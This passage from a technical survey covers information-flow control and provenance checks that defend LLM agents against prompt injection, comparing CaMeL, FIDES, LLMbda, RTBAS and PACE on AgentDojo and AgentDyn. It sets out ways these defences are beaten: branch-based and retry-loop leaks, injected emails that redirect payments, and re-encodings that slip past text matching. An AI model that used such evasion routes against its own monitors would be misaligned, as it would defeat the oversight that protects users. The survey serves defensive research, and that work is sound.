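In Denning's remedy, the compiler checks the program before it runs, finds every variable that a branch could change, and raises those variables' labels whether or not the branch runs. Fixed labels also solve the problem. If c has to stay public, Fenton's machine skips the assignment on line 2, and b ends up true in both cases. A more recent approach, which Garby and colleagues adopt from Austin and Flanagan, stops the program when code inside a secret branch would change something public, so the program halts on line 2 when a is false.

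Untaken branches inside the model don't make the labels unsound, because the reply always gets the full label of the context, but untaken branches in the code around the model can. Suppose a program tells the model "set x to true" only if some secret is true, and later asks for the value of x. If the secret is false, the program sends no message, so the conversation's label doesn't rise, but the model's answer still reveals the secret. LLMbda stops the run when the program tries to send that message. An agent's failure to act can also matter. If an email causes the model not to pay Dana, there is no `pay` call for a tracker to label.

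### Two leaks in CaMeL

Fenton's leak also occurs in CaMeL, an agent design in which one model writes a program from the user's request and an interpreter tracks labels while running it. Garby and colleagues constructed a program that leaks a secret despite this tracking.

Suppose a bank balance is secret, and an attacker wants an email to go out only if the balance is above some threshold. CaMeL blocks a program that sends the email inside a branch that depends on the balance. But a program can instead set a variable called `rich` to true, then change it to false if the balance is low. When the balance is high, the second assignment doesn't run, so `rich` stays true and public. A later branch that tests `rich` seems to depend only on public data, so CaMeL allows the email.

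The other leak is outside the interpreter, in an ordinary Python loop that tracks no labels and has the model try again when a program fails. Whether the policy blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can reveal one bit. Many trackers accept a leak of one bit per run, but this loop starts every attempt with clean labels, so a program that adapts its question each time can extract the whole secret. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to find any whole-number balance from 0 to 1,048,575. CaMeL's designers knew that error messages could carry information between attempts and censor them, but Garby and colleagues point out that this comes with no formal guarantee. In 1976, Denning warned of a similar leak, in which a program could deliberately commit x violations and its owner could then learn x from the log of aborted operations.

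Garby and colleagues also note that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once it is inserted into fixed text. This is an ordinary bug in the join rule and is probably easy to fix.

These findings show that CaMeL's tracker is unsound, but not that attackers can readily exploit it. CaMeL's planning model doesn't read untrusted text directly, so an attacker would need some other way to make it write an exploitable program. No attack succeeded when Garby and colleagues ran AgentDojo with CaMeL's policy checks on. They present LLMbda as a rival to CaMeL, so they may not be neutral, but anyone can check the branch example by hand.

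### Why one log can't settle the matter

In the earlier log, the agent reads the emails and then pays 40 euros to Milan. Whether the emails interfered with that payment depends on what the agent would have paid if the emails had been different. The log can't show this because it records only the run that took place.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, distinguish trace properties from hyperproperties. A trace is the record of one run. A trace property, such as "no payment exceeds 100 euros", is a requirement that each trace must meet on its own. Noninterference is not a trace property, because whether one trace is acceptable depends on which other traces the system can produce. It is a hyperproperty, a requirement on the whole set of traces. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, surveys formal languages for stating hyperproperties and methods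 for checking them.

A tester can expose a violation in a deterministic agent by running it twice with the same request and contact list but different emails. If the payments differ, the emails affected them, which violates noninterference. If the payments match, the tester has learned only about those two sets of emails. Programmers can prove noninterference for some ordinary programs by joining two copies of the program and reasoning about all their inputs at once. Nobody currently knows how to do this when each copy contains a large language model.

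Removing runs from a system, as a guardrail does, can also make the system violate a hyperproperty it satisfied before. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a system that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are 0 and 1 whatever the secret is, so it leaks nothing under a definition that considers only possible outputs. If a filter leaves only the runs that output the secret bit, the system leaks it every time.

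### What a run-time monitor can enforce

A drop-in wrapper watches one run as it happens. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* describes which policies such a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and stops the program before a violation. Whether a run complies with the policy must depend on that run alone. A bad beginning must count as a violation whatever might come later, since the program could stop at any moment. Every violation must also show up after a finite number of steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are safety properties. "Never pay anyone outside the contact list" is a safety property, but "Always answer the user eventually" is not, because an unfinished run might still end with an answer.

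Noninterference is not a safety property in this sense, so no such monitor can enforce exactly noninterference. In later models described in Basin (2012), the monitor can also insert or suppress actions, much as hooks in coding agents can rewrite a call. A wrapper with those powers can change what happens in a run, but it still observes only that run and not the others that could have happened.

A monitor can, however, enforce a stricter safety property that implies noninterference. Schneider's example is a rule that forbids sending messages after reading a file, which a monitor can apply by remembering only whether a file has been read. The equivalent here is "no call to `pay` after the first call to `read_email`". Two runs with the same trusted inputs and random choices but different emails are identical until the first `read_email`, so they contain the same payments up to that point. After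 it, neither contains any. The payments therefore match for every possible pair of mailboxes, regardless of how the model works, provided that emails can reach the agent only through `read_email` and money can leave only through `pay`.

The drawback is that the monitor also stops runs in which the agent did nothing wrong. Like the label rule, it refuses Dana's 40-euro payment whenever the agent opens the mailbox first.

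### Weaker guarantees

Most practical trackers guarantee less than noninterference. Balliu, Schoepe and Sabelfeld's *We are Family* describes a range from taint tracking, which follows only data, to full information-flow control, which also follows the program's branching. Moving toward full information-flow control makes tracking sounder but less permissive.

Explicit secrecy is the security guarantee that corresponds to taint tracking. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues introduced it in *Explicit Secrecy* because many taint trackers were in use but few people had asked what security policy they enforced. Roughly, a run satisfies explicit secrecy if repeating the same sequence of steps with a different secret would produce the same outputs. They proved that the core rules of several popular trackers meet this standard.

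Fenton's program shows what explicit secrecy leaves out. When a is true, the program sets b and c to false and then sets b to true. None of these steps uses a, so the run satisfies explicit secrecy even though b reveals a. A program can rebuild an entire secret this way by testing each digit in turn. The integrity version has the same gap. In STEERED, a tracker that followed only the account number would trace it from the trusted contact list to `pay` and allow the payment. According to Garby and colleagues, FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built, guarantees explicit secrecy for confidential data and deliberately ignores secrets that flow through the program's choices.

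Termination-insensitive noninterference also covers implicit flows. It requires that if two runs differ only in their secrets and both finish, an outsider sees the same outputs. It doesn't cover whether a run finishes, and a run that a policy check stops counts as unfinished. Fenton's program satisfies this definition under the rule that halts it on line 2, because only one of the two runs finishes, but anyone who notices the halt learns the value of a. Each run leaks a single bit this way, and CaMeL's retry loop multiplies the leak.

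LLMbda's theorem extends this guarantee to models that answer at random. Let μ(o) be the probability of each observable outcome o given one value of the secret, and ν(o) the probability given another. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that the run is stuck or never ends. Garby and colleagues call μ and ν compatible if a single distribution, with a total of at most 1, is at least as large as both at every outcome. This is the same as requiring

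Σₒ max(μ(o), ν(o)) ≤ 1

Suppose that, given one secret, the agent sends an email with probability 0.6 and sends nothing with probability 0.4. Given the other, it sends an email with probability 0.5, sends nothing with probability 0.4, and a policy check stops it with probability 0.1. Across the two secrets, the larger probability is 0.6 for sending an email and 0.4 for sending nothing. These add up to 1, so the definition allows the difference. If the second secret instead gave probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, with no stopped runs, the sum would be 1.1, and the agent would violate the definition. Garby and colleagues first tried comparing only the runs that finish. The allowed example would then count as a leak, because the probabilities of sending an email would be 0.6 and about 0.56.

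They also bound the difference between the two distributions. If d_μ and d_ν are the probabilities of not finishing, then

½ Σₒ |μ(o) − ν(o)| ≤ (d_μ + d_ν) / 2

In the allowed example, both sides equal 0.05. If every run finishes, the distributions must be identical. If one secret always stops the run and the other never does, the bound rises to 0.5, and an observer who can detect the stop learns which secret it was.

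The proof uses an imaginary interpreter that replaces any computation with an empty result as soon as its label goes above what the observer may see. This interpreter behaves identically for both secrets because it never touches the part that differs. It also finishes at least as often as the real one, so its distribution of outcomes is at least as large as both μ and ν, which makes μ and ν compatible. Garby and colleagues checked the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. The proof covers every program in LLMbda, including programs that a model writes while the agent is running. They also verified the interpreter that calls the model.

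The theorem still depends on someone labeling the sources correctly and putting checks at the sinks. Garby and colleagues model tools and data as parts of the program, but real mailboxes and banks are outside it. The outcomes don't include running time, so an attacker who times the agent's replies could learn more than the theorem accounts for.

LLMbda also lets a program endorse a value, which relabels it from untrusted to trusted. A second theorem shows that endorsement can't release secrets, but the endorsed value loses its integrity protection. In the LLMbda tests, attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to follow payment instructions in a file, which is the NEEDED case.

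### Is noninterference the right goal?

Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, objects that noninterference is too strong for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that answers emailed meeting requests with the user's free times sends outsiders information from a private calendar, so it violates noninterference every time it works as intended. The usual answer is declassification, a rule that lists which secrets the agent may release. But somebody has to write a rule for each task, and the rule doesn't distinguish what the agent discloses because of an injection from what it would have disclosed anyway.

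Dongol proposes relative security instead. It compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted content. The agent is relatively secure if injections never let an attacker distinguish two values of the user's data that the attacker couldn't distinguish through the reference agent with any input.

If an email tells the meeting assistant to send the user's calendar and the assistant obeys, the assistant is still relatively secure against that injection, because a genuine meeting request would have revealed the same calendar. It is not relatively secure if an injection gets it to send a password reset code it also holds, because no meeting request would make the reference agent send the code.

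Whether the tracking is sound depends on what the attacker can observe. In another of Dongol's examples, the user approves the exact text of a reply, and an injection tries to send a secret in its place. The monitor lets the injected message through only if the secret matches the approved text. An attacker who sees only the contents of the messages learns nothing, but one who sees their timing can tell that the reply came a step early, and so learns that the secret matched.

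Dongol has proved results of this kind for a range of small example agents, along with a general theorem about fences (rules that withdraw tools once the agent reads untrusted content), and checked them all by computer. But the definition requires a plan fixed before the agent reads anything untrusted. An agent whose model chooses each call as it goes, like the one in the running example, has no such plan, so there is no reference agent to compare it with. Relative security also concerns only leaks. If an injection makes the agent pay Milan instead of Dana and the attacker learns nothing from it, the payment does not violate the definition.

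## How do agents built on information-flow control work, and what do they cost?

Under the join rule, the 40 euros for Dana become untrusted because the model that writes the `pay` call has already read the day's emails. Several agent designs avoid this by keeping strangers' text away from the model that plans and calls tools. A second model, which can't call tools, reads that text instead. The agent can then pay Dana and still refuse an account number that came from an email, but it does badly on tasks in which the next step depends on what a stranger wrote.

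### A planner that doesn't read the mail

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes using two models to handle requests such as adding the action items from a colleague's latest email to a to-do list. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools, while a quarantined model reads emails and web pages and has no tools. Ordinary software stores each result under a name such as `$VAR1`, and the privileged model works only with the names. It can request a summary of `$VAR1`, to be stored as `$VAR2`, and have the software show `$VAR2` to the user without either text entering the privileged model's prompt.

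An attacker can still hijack the quarantined model through an email, but that model can only return text. The attacker can therefore corrupt the summary but can't start a payment. The weak point is the arguments of the tool calls. If the user asks the agent to pay an invoice, the privileged model may plan to extract the account number from `$VAR1` and send the payment there. The attacker can't change that plan but can still supply the number. Willison later praised CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, for addressing a flaw in his pattern.

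### The four emails in CaMeL

In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a complete program in a Python-like language from the user's request, before any tool has run. For the running example, the program might look like this:

```
emails  = read_email("today")
summary = ask_quarantined("Summarise these emails", emails)
dana    = find_contact("Dana")
pay(dana.account, 40)
show(summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program line by line. It tags every value with its origin and permitted readers, and combines the tags of a call's inputs to tag the result. Before a tool runs, the interpreter checks the tags against that tool's policy and allows or refuses the call.

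Here, `summary` carries the emails' tag, but `dana.account` and the number 40 don't, because the model wrote the program from the request alone. The interpreter therefore allows the payment, even though the agent opened the mailbox first.

The COPIED and REWRITTEN emails fail because no line of this program passes anything from the emails to `pay`. The tags start to matter if the program does extract an account number:

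```
number = ask_quarantined("Find the account number", emails)
```

If the email gives the number in words, the quarantined model may return digits that appear nowhere in the original. The interpreter still tags `number` as untrusted, because `emails` was an input to the call and the tag doesn't depend on matching strings. Translating, summarising or encoding the text takes another call with a tagged input, so the output is tagged too. Rewriting alone therefore can't remove the tag, although the bugs described in the previous section can.

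STEERED fails because the privileged model wrote "Dana" into the program before the agent opened the emails. If the user had asked the agent to pay whichever contact requested money today, the program would have to take the name from an email. The contact's account number would then carry the emails' tag too, because the lookup used that name.

In NEEDED, the program must take the account number from the email and pass it to `pay`, so a strict policy blocks the payment. Account numbers from genuine and forged invoices have the same tags, so no rule about tags can accept one and reject the other. Either the user has to review and approve the payment, or something has to endorse the number. Both require a judgement about the invoice that can't be made from the tags.

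### Hidden variables in FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, keeps the ordinary agent loop, in which the model chooses one tool call at a time. It tracks a label for the model's context and compares it with the label of each incoming tool result. If adding part of the result would raise the context's label, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. It can do this field by field, so the model may see when an email arrived but not its text.

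The model can pass a variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model process it, or inspect it. Inspecting a variable adds its text to the model's context, which taints everything the model writes afterwards. In the running example, the model could call `read_email`, pay Dana while its context is still trusted, and then inspect the emails to write the summary.

A tool call and its arguments can have different labels, so a developer can set separate rules for them. For `send_message`, the developer can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but allow untrusted text in the body. FIDES can then send a colleague a summary of emails from outsiders, though an attacker could still corrupt the summary.

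Some tasks need a small piece of information from untrusted text before the agent can continue. If the user asks the agent to create a calendar event if an email proposes a meeting, the planner has to learn whether one does. FIDES can force the quarantined model to answer only true or false, or to choose from a fixed list, and it records the type of answer in the label. Types form an order too:

bool ⊑ enum ⊑ string

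A policy can then accept a true-or-false answer in a trusted action because the attacker controls at most one bit. Costa and colleagues reason that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to carry an injection. But an attacker needs fewer than six bits to choose one of 50 contacts, which is enough to send Dana's money to Milan. Garby and colleagues object that when a constrained answer like this gets past a policy, nobody can tell from the run whether it was a harmless exception or a real leak. Costa and colleagues left constrained answers out of their AgentDojo tests, so those results don't settle the matter.

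### Removing labels that didn't matter

Other researchers keep a single model and try to find out which inputs it needed. *RTBAS* (2025) describes an agent that screens its context before each tool call, keeps the labels of the data that the screener considers relevant, and redacts the rest. The paper tests two screeners, one a language model acting as a judge and the other based on attention weights. For the payment to Dana, a good screener would keep the request and Dana's contact entry and redact the emails, and the call would be trusted. According to the paper, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated its policies on AgentDojo and lost less than 2% of the agent's utility under attack.

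Siddiqui and colleagues proposed a related method, permissive label propagation, which Costa and colleagues summarise. It looks for the messages that influenced a reply, then has the model generate the reply again from those messages alone. If S is the set of messages kept, then

reply = M(mᵢ : i ∈ S)  and  label(reply) = ⊔ label(mᵢ) for i in S

The software must remove an email's text from the prompt along with its label. If it removed only the label, a screener that wrongly dismissed the email could let an attacker's account number reach `pay` marked as trusted. Once the text is gone, the model can't copy or rewrite the number, whatever mistakes the screener makes.

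The result still falls short of noninterference, because the screener chooses S after reading all the messages. The reply therefore depends on the removed messages through that choice, and Denning's rule, strictly applied, would restore their labels. Suppose the contact list has two people called Dana. An email might cause the screener to keep the wrong Dana's entry and discard the right one. The email is then removed from the context, and the model writes a payment to the wrong person that counts as trusted. This is the same problem as in STEERED, except that the target is the screener. A fixed set of AgentDojo attacks wouldn't reveal it unless some of them targeted the screener. Narisetty and colleagues classify RTBAS's handling of implicit flows as partly heuristic.

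### What the separation costs on AgentDojo

Narisetty and colleagues cite results from CaMeL's own paper. In tests under attack with OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

Costa and colleagues measured the effect of labels more directly by adding them to an ordinary agent and then to FIDES. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed with GPT-4o without attacks.

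| Agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, labels enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, labels enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The second row shows label creep, where labels tend to spread until they block nearly everything useful. This didn't affect the travel tasks because most of their tools may run in an untrusted context as long as no secret leaks.

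FIDES reduces label creep but still completes far fewer tasks than the undefended agent, averaging 50% across the four suites compared with 84%. With its checks switched off, FIDES completed 61%. The checks therefore caused less than a third of the loss, and the rest came from GPT-4o's difficulty in working with hidden variables. GPT-4o sometimes confused variable names, and in one Slack task it tainted its context by fetching a list of channels it didn't need. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised FIDES's result on the travel tasks from 41% to 68%, so the loss from this difficulty should shrink as models improve.

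The loss caused by the rules is harder to reduce. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of tool calls and one final answer would solve it whatever the data contain. If ⟦t⟧(d) is the set of action sequences that solve task t when the data are d, this means that

⋂ ⟦t⟧(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all possible d

By their count, 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks fail this condition, compared with 5% of the workspace tasks.

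The security results were much better. The same attack succeeded 152 times against the ordinary agent, 21 times against FIDES with its checks off, and never with them on. These counts exclude attacks that AgentDojo scored as successful but Costa and colleagues rejected after reviewing them by hand, including three against FIDES with its checks on. Across all the agents they tested, the rejected cases included calls that a policy had blocked and Slack messages that the policy permitted.

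### Banking tasks and endorsement

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the 16 tasks in AgentDojo's banking suite, three times each. With GPT-5.2, CaMeL completed 67% of runs with its policies off and 37.5% with them on. With MiMo-v2.5, the figures were 71% and 37.5%. The confidence intervals are wide, at ±21 to 27 percentage points, but the drop is large and appears with both models.

They also report a similar result for TypeGuard, another group's system. TypeGuard completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without policies and 8 with them, and CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions. TypeGuard's designers note that many of these tasks involve flows that no secure policy would allow.

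CaMeL's 77% is consistent with these results. It was measured on all four suites with a different model, and banking and Slack have the most tasks that depend on the data.

Garby and colleagues' agent, Randori, runs in LLMbda with its label checks always on. To avoid CaMeL's leaky retry loop, the model tests and corrects its program in an artificial world that contains no real untrusted data before running it on the real account. Randori completed 75% of the banking runs with either GPT-5.2 or Qwen3.7-plus, and 65% with MiMo-v2.5.

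Part of Randori's higher score comes from endorsement. The planning model can include a line in its program that declares a particular value trusted, but only before it reads any outside data. If the user asks it to pay the bill in a file, it can endorse the account number that will be read from that file. When Garby and colleagues disabled endorsement, the completion rate fell from 75% to 62.5% with Qwen3.7-plus and from 65% to 54% with MiMo-v2.5.

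Attacks succeeded in two of Randori's 1,296 attacked runs. Both used this permission and put a forged request in place of the user's payment file. According to Garby and colleagues, both the attack and the legitimate payment fail without endorsement.

The total of 1,296 runs also overstates how heavily the labels were tested. In 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attack needs a tool that the honest program never calls, so separating the planner from the data is normally enough to stop it. The labels matter mainly in the other 47 combinations, which account for 423 runs and both failures.

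The comparison with CaMeL isn't entirely even, because Randori implements only some of CaMeL's policies and lets the planning model grant exceptions that those policies would refuse. It is fairer to say that Randori gets more banking work done by accepting a known risk in NEEDED. With its policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the 588 security tests that ran to completion.

CaMeL's policies were necessary even where the separation should have been sufficient. One banking task requires the agent to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. With the policies off, the planning model wrote a small interpreter that could call any tool named in the file. Whoever wrote the file could control the agent, even though the planner had never read it. Garby and colleagues saw this attack succeed twice.

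### When the plan has to change

Most AgentDojo tasks suit a design that plans in advance. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring the agent to change its plan. (Costa and colleagues' percentages imply about 20 data-dependent tasks, so the count depends heavily on the definition.) They therefore wrote 60 new tasks involving shopping, GitHub and everyday errands, and paired them with attacks to make 560 test cases. Each task requires the agent to replan as it goes and follow at least one helpful third-party instruction, such as a login prompt on a checkout page. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo.

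These are some of the results with GPT-4o:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Protect AI's classifier | 0% | 0.9% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 60.0% | 27.2% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks with any model. Li and colleagues attribute this to its fixed program, which can't respond to a login page that wasn't in the plan. Since it completed nothing, its perfect security score is not very informative. DRIFT also plans in advance but can revise its constraints during the run, and it kept roughly half the undefended agent's utility. Detectors had trouble too, because a classifier that flags every instruction also removes the ones the task needs.

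A carefully configured CaMeL would probably lose less than the zero suggests. Li and colleagues told the agents to complete every task without asking the user for confirmation, so the test doesn't show how many more tasks they could have completed with a few approvals. The policies may also have contributed to the result. *AutoDojo* (2026) uses AgentDyn's tasks to test other defences but leaves CaMeL out because it would need extensive policies for each suite. It cites Li and colleagues' zeros but doesn't report replicating them. Li and colleagues didn't test FIDES, which can inspect a page and continue with restricted powers.

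### Approvals, and the designers' reply

When a rule blocks a legitimate action, the agent usually asks the user to approve it. Too many requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people click "yes" without reading. Costa and colleagues give this as a reason not to rely on human approval.

Several of the FIDES designers reply that the usual comparison is unfair. Many real agents already ask for approval before consequential actions, so an undefended agent that never asks is the wrong baseline. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* therefore counts the approvals a task needs. For n tasks, let v(i) be the number of calls in run i that violate the policy. The completion rate with at most k approvals per task is

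TCR@k = (1/n) · |{i : run i succeeds and v(i) ≤ k}|

Earlier studies compared a defended agent allowed no approvals (k = 0) with an undefended agent that effectively had unlimited approvals. On AgentDojo, basic label tracking reduced approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of tasks completed.

The same researchers built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that gives the model the labels and rules so that it can take them into account when planning. Before revealing a hidden variable, the model has to justify this and list the calls it expects to make afterwards. Without any approvals, Prudentia completed up to 9% more AgentDojo tasks than FIDES, and it needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals overall. It needed no approvals on WASP, a benchmark whose tasks are all data-independent.

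Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse data instead of approving each action. If an email contains a ten-item to-do list, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls. But if the email also contains an instruction the user overlooked, the agent can then follow that instruction without asking. The researchers rejected a similar shortcut for releasing secrets, because whether a release is appropriate depends too much on the particular action.

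These metrics count how often the agent would have to ask for approval in harmless runs, assuming the user would approve every call in a successful run. They don't measure whether users who are asked less often are better at spotting a malicious call, which the argument about fatigue depends on.

### Writing the rules and rebuilding the agent

Developers also have to label the sources and write the policies. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a gateway that adds labels to tools connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking agents to outside services. For each tool, a developer has to specify the structure of its results, write a function that carries labels from arguments to results, and write or choose a policy. Each of AgentDyn's suites has 27 to 39 tools. Microsoft suggests deriving cruder rules from annotations that some tools already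 have, for example by treating everything from tools that reach the open internet as untrusted.

Mistakes in labeling tools can remove the protection without anyone noticing. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) warns that FIDES treats a tool as trusted and public if the developer forgets to label it. Microsoft's documentation instead gives the default as untrusted and public, which is safer but protects only integrity. Under either default, if an unlabeled tool returns salaries, the labels won't stop the agent from publishing them, because the salaries are treated as public.

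Existing agents also need changes to use these designs. According to Narisetty and colleagues, adopting the Dual LLM pattern or CaMeL requires rebuilding the agent, and adopting FIDES requires switching to its planner. They consider RTBAS a partial retrofit.

Microsoft has made FIDES easier to adopt for developers who already use its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. They can attach it with a configuration object, label their tools, and first run it in a mode that records labels without blocking anything. By default, FIDES hides untrusted results from the main model. The main model then works from references and summaries instead of the original text, which requires calls to a second model. Developers can turn the hiding off, but then one untrusted message taints the rest of the run unless the developer explicitly drops it. Microsoft lists this as a current limitation and is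 considering labels that apply to single messages or fade when the conversation is condensed.

### Adoption by late 2026

In August 2026, an SC Media article claimed that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL or the Dual LLM pattern, citing Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot Agent and Gemini CLI as examples. It also said that no production-grade version of CaMeL existed. The author works at the security company Sophos and recommends other controls, such as sandboxes and isolated credentials.

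Microsoft's pages support a narrower claim. On 20 May 2026, Microsoft announced that FIDES ships in the core package of its Agent Framework from version 1.3.0. That release includes a quarantined model and hidden variables, so the Dual LLM pattern had reached a major vendor's framework three months before the article appeared. But Microsoft marks the feature as experimental, developers have to opt in, and the documentation describes it as available only in Python.

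GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent that runs in a terminal, also has experimental label tracking behind a feature flag. According to Microsoft, it keeps one label for the whole context and so far enforces rules only for selected tools from GitHub's own MCP server. That server can now label its results, marking files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. Text that an employee pastes from a stranger's email into a private issue would therefore count as trusted.

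## How does a provenance check added to an existing agent work?

A developer can attach a provenance check to the hooks that run before and after each tool call, without rebuilding the agent. These hooks don't show how the model chose an argument, so the check has to infer the argument's source, usually by searching for its text in results the agent has already received.

### Record, intercept, compare

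In outline, the wrapper works like this:

```
untrusted = []                  # text that outsiders can write
trusted   = [user_request]      # text that only the user can write

after a tool returns a result:
    if outsiders can write the result:   add it to untrusted
    if only the user can write it:       add it to trusted

before a tool runs:
    if the tool is not a sink:           allow the call
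    for each protected argument a:
        if the rule refuses a:           block the call or ask the user
    allow the call
```

In the running example, the day's emails go into the untrusted record and Dana's contact entry goes into the trusted one. When the model calls `pay`, the wrapper applies its rule to the account number and the amount.

The most obvious rule is to refuse any argument that appears in the untrusted record. In *A security check with no model in it*, Bamdad describes taintline, a tool that applies this rule to logs of agent runs before developers merge a code change. It reports an error if text from a source, such as a web page, reappears in a later call to a sink, such as a shell command, with no approval or validation step in between. The same log always produces the same verdict, so the tool can block a merge automatically, whereas an LLM judge might give a different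 verdict on a second run. Bamdad acknowledges that the tool misses values the model has transformed and that it doesn't prove noninterference.

### Taint inference in web applications

Security researchers used this method on web applications before LLM agents existed. Sekar (2009), in *An Efficient Black-box Technique for Defeating Web Application Attacks*, observed that taint tracking inside a program was effective but hard to deploy, because it required deep changes to the program and often more than doubled its running time. The alternative, called taint inference, was to treat the application as a black box and compare incoming requests with outgoing commands and database queries.

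One of Sekar's examples is SquirrelMail, a webmail program that pasted a recipient's name from a web request into a command for encryption software. An attacker could add a second command after the name and make the server delete files. A monitor with access to both the request and the finished command can find text from the request in the command without tracking what the program did in between. Sekar tested the technique on applications written in PHP, Java and C, and measured an overhead below 5%.

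A match alone doesn't prove an attack, because SquirrelMail was supposed to put the recipient's name in the command. The monitor also needs a policy for how much of the command a request may control. Because commands and queries have a grammar, the policy can let a request supply a name but not a new command. Grammar doesn't help with a payment, because the attacker's account number fills one argument of `pay`, exactly as Dana's does.

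Halfond, Orso and Manolios (2006) had already proposed positive tainting, a defence against SQL injection that marks the trusted parts of a query instead of the untrusted ones. It then uses the query's syntax to decide whether the remaining text is acceptable where it appears. A monitor can also infer the trusted parts by matching pieces of the query against the program's own code. Researchers later found attacks that exploit weaknesses in inferring either trusted or untrusted parts, even though web applications often pass input along with few changes.

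### Two rules that fail in opposite directions

The same two options exist for an agent. Let U be the untrusted record and T the trusted one:

- Untrusted matching refuses an argument a if a occurs in some text in U.
- Trusted matching refuses an argument a unless a occurs in some text in T.

Untrusted matching fails open. If the model changes the attacker's account number in a way the search doesn't cover, the wrapper finds no match and allows the payment. With trusted matching, the wrapper blocks the same payment because the changed number isn't in the trusted record either, so the check fails closed.

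| Case | Untrusted matching | Trusted matching |
|---|---|---|
| COPIED | Refuses, because the account number is in the email | Refuses, because the number is in neither the request nor the contact list |
| REWRITTEN | Allows, because the email contains words and the call contains digits | Refuses, because the digits are not in any trusted text |
| STEERED | Allows, because Milan's number is not in the email | Allows, because Milan's number is in the contact list |
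| NEEDED | Refuses the payment the user wants | Refuses it too |
| 40 euros to Dana | Allows, unless an email happens to contain "40" | Allows |

Unlike the strict tracker described earlier, both rules can let Dana's payment through after the agent has read the mailbox, but this also means that neither stops STEERED. Trusted matching still confines payments to accounts the user has listed, and a wrapper can base a guarantee on this limit. In NEEDED, the most useful response is probably to show the user the account number and the email it came from.

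Trusted matching also refuses values that have been harmlessly transformed. If the user writes "forty euros" and the call contains 40, the check finds no match in the request. If the contact list stores account numbers with spaces and the bank's tool expects none, every payment fails. A developer can fix both problems with ordinary code that converts numbers and removes spaces before comparing. This is safe as long as the conversion never makes two different accounts match. Adding conversions to untrusted matching helps less, because each one catches only one way of disguising a value and the attacker can use another.

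Trusted matching doesn't work for some arguments. A summary of today's emails won't appear word for word in anything the user wrote, so the rule would stop the agent from sending one. Developers therefore have to decide which arguments to protect, such as accounts and recipients, and which may contain outsiders' text.

### Short values and a contaminated record

The amount of 40 euros shows how coincidences can mislead both rules. A newsletter advertising 40% off puts "40" in the untrusted record, and untrusted matching then blocks Dana's payment. In trusted matching, a coincidence has the opposite effect and lets a bad value through. For a string of k digits and a record with n places where it could start, the chance of an accidental match is about

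1 − (1 − 10^(−k))^n

Suppose the contact list holds 50 account numbers of 20 random digits each. The chance that a given amount occurs somewhere inside them is about 99.99% for two digits, 59% for three and 8% for four. So an attacker who gets the agent to pay 900 euros instead of 40 would have better than even odds of passing the check. The chance that a given 20-digit account number occurs in the list is less than one in 10^18.

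The remedy is to compare whole values with the right kind of text. An amount must equal a number in the user's request, and an account must equal an account field in the contact list. The check can still miss mix-ups. If the user asks the agent to pay Dana 40 euros and Milan 90, an email could make the agent swap the amounts, and every value would still match.

Untrusted text can also enter the trusted record. Suppose the model searches the contact list for an account number from an attacker's email, and the tool returns a message that it found no contact with that number. If the wrapper adds the whole message to the trusted record, the attacker's number is now trusted. The same happens if the agent saves a summary of the emails as a note and reads it back with a tool that the developer has marked as trusted. The wrapper should record only the fields that the user wrote, and it should track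 where the text in a saved file came from.

### PACE and its list of re-encodings

*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a wrapper that searches for more than exact copies of earlier values. Before each tool call, software outside the model stores a fixed copy of the arguments and compares them with values it has already seen. A match links the argument to the earlier value and its origin. If nothing matches, the software records the argument as a new value with no link to an earlier one. The recorded origin therefore depends on string matching and on the developer's labels for the sources.

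A further search looks for secrets hidden in outgoing calls. For a stored secret x and an argument y, PACE reports a match if

ψ(x) occurs in canon_ψ(y) for some ψ in Ψ

Ψ is a fixed list of conversions that includes the raw text, changes of case and spacing, standard encodings such as base64 and hexadecimal, common digests (fixed-length fingerprints of a text) and prefixes of a fixed length. For each comparison, canon_ψ puts y into a suitable form, such as lower case if the comparison ignores capitals. If an email contains Dana's account number in base64, PACE encodes its own copy of the number and finds the result in the email. It can also recognise a digest, which nobody can decode, by computing the digest of a number it already holds.

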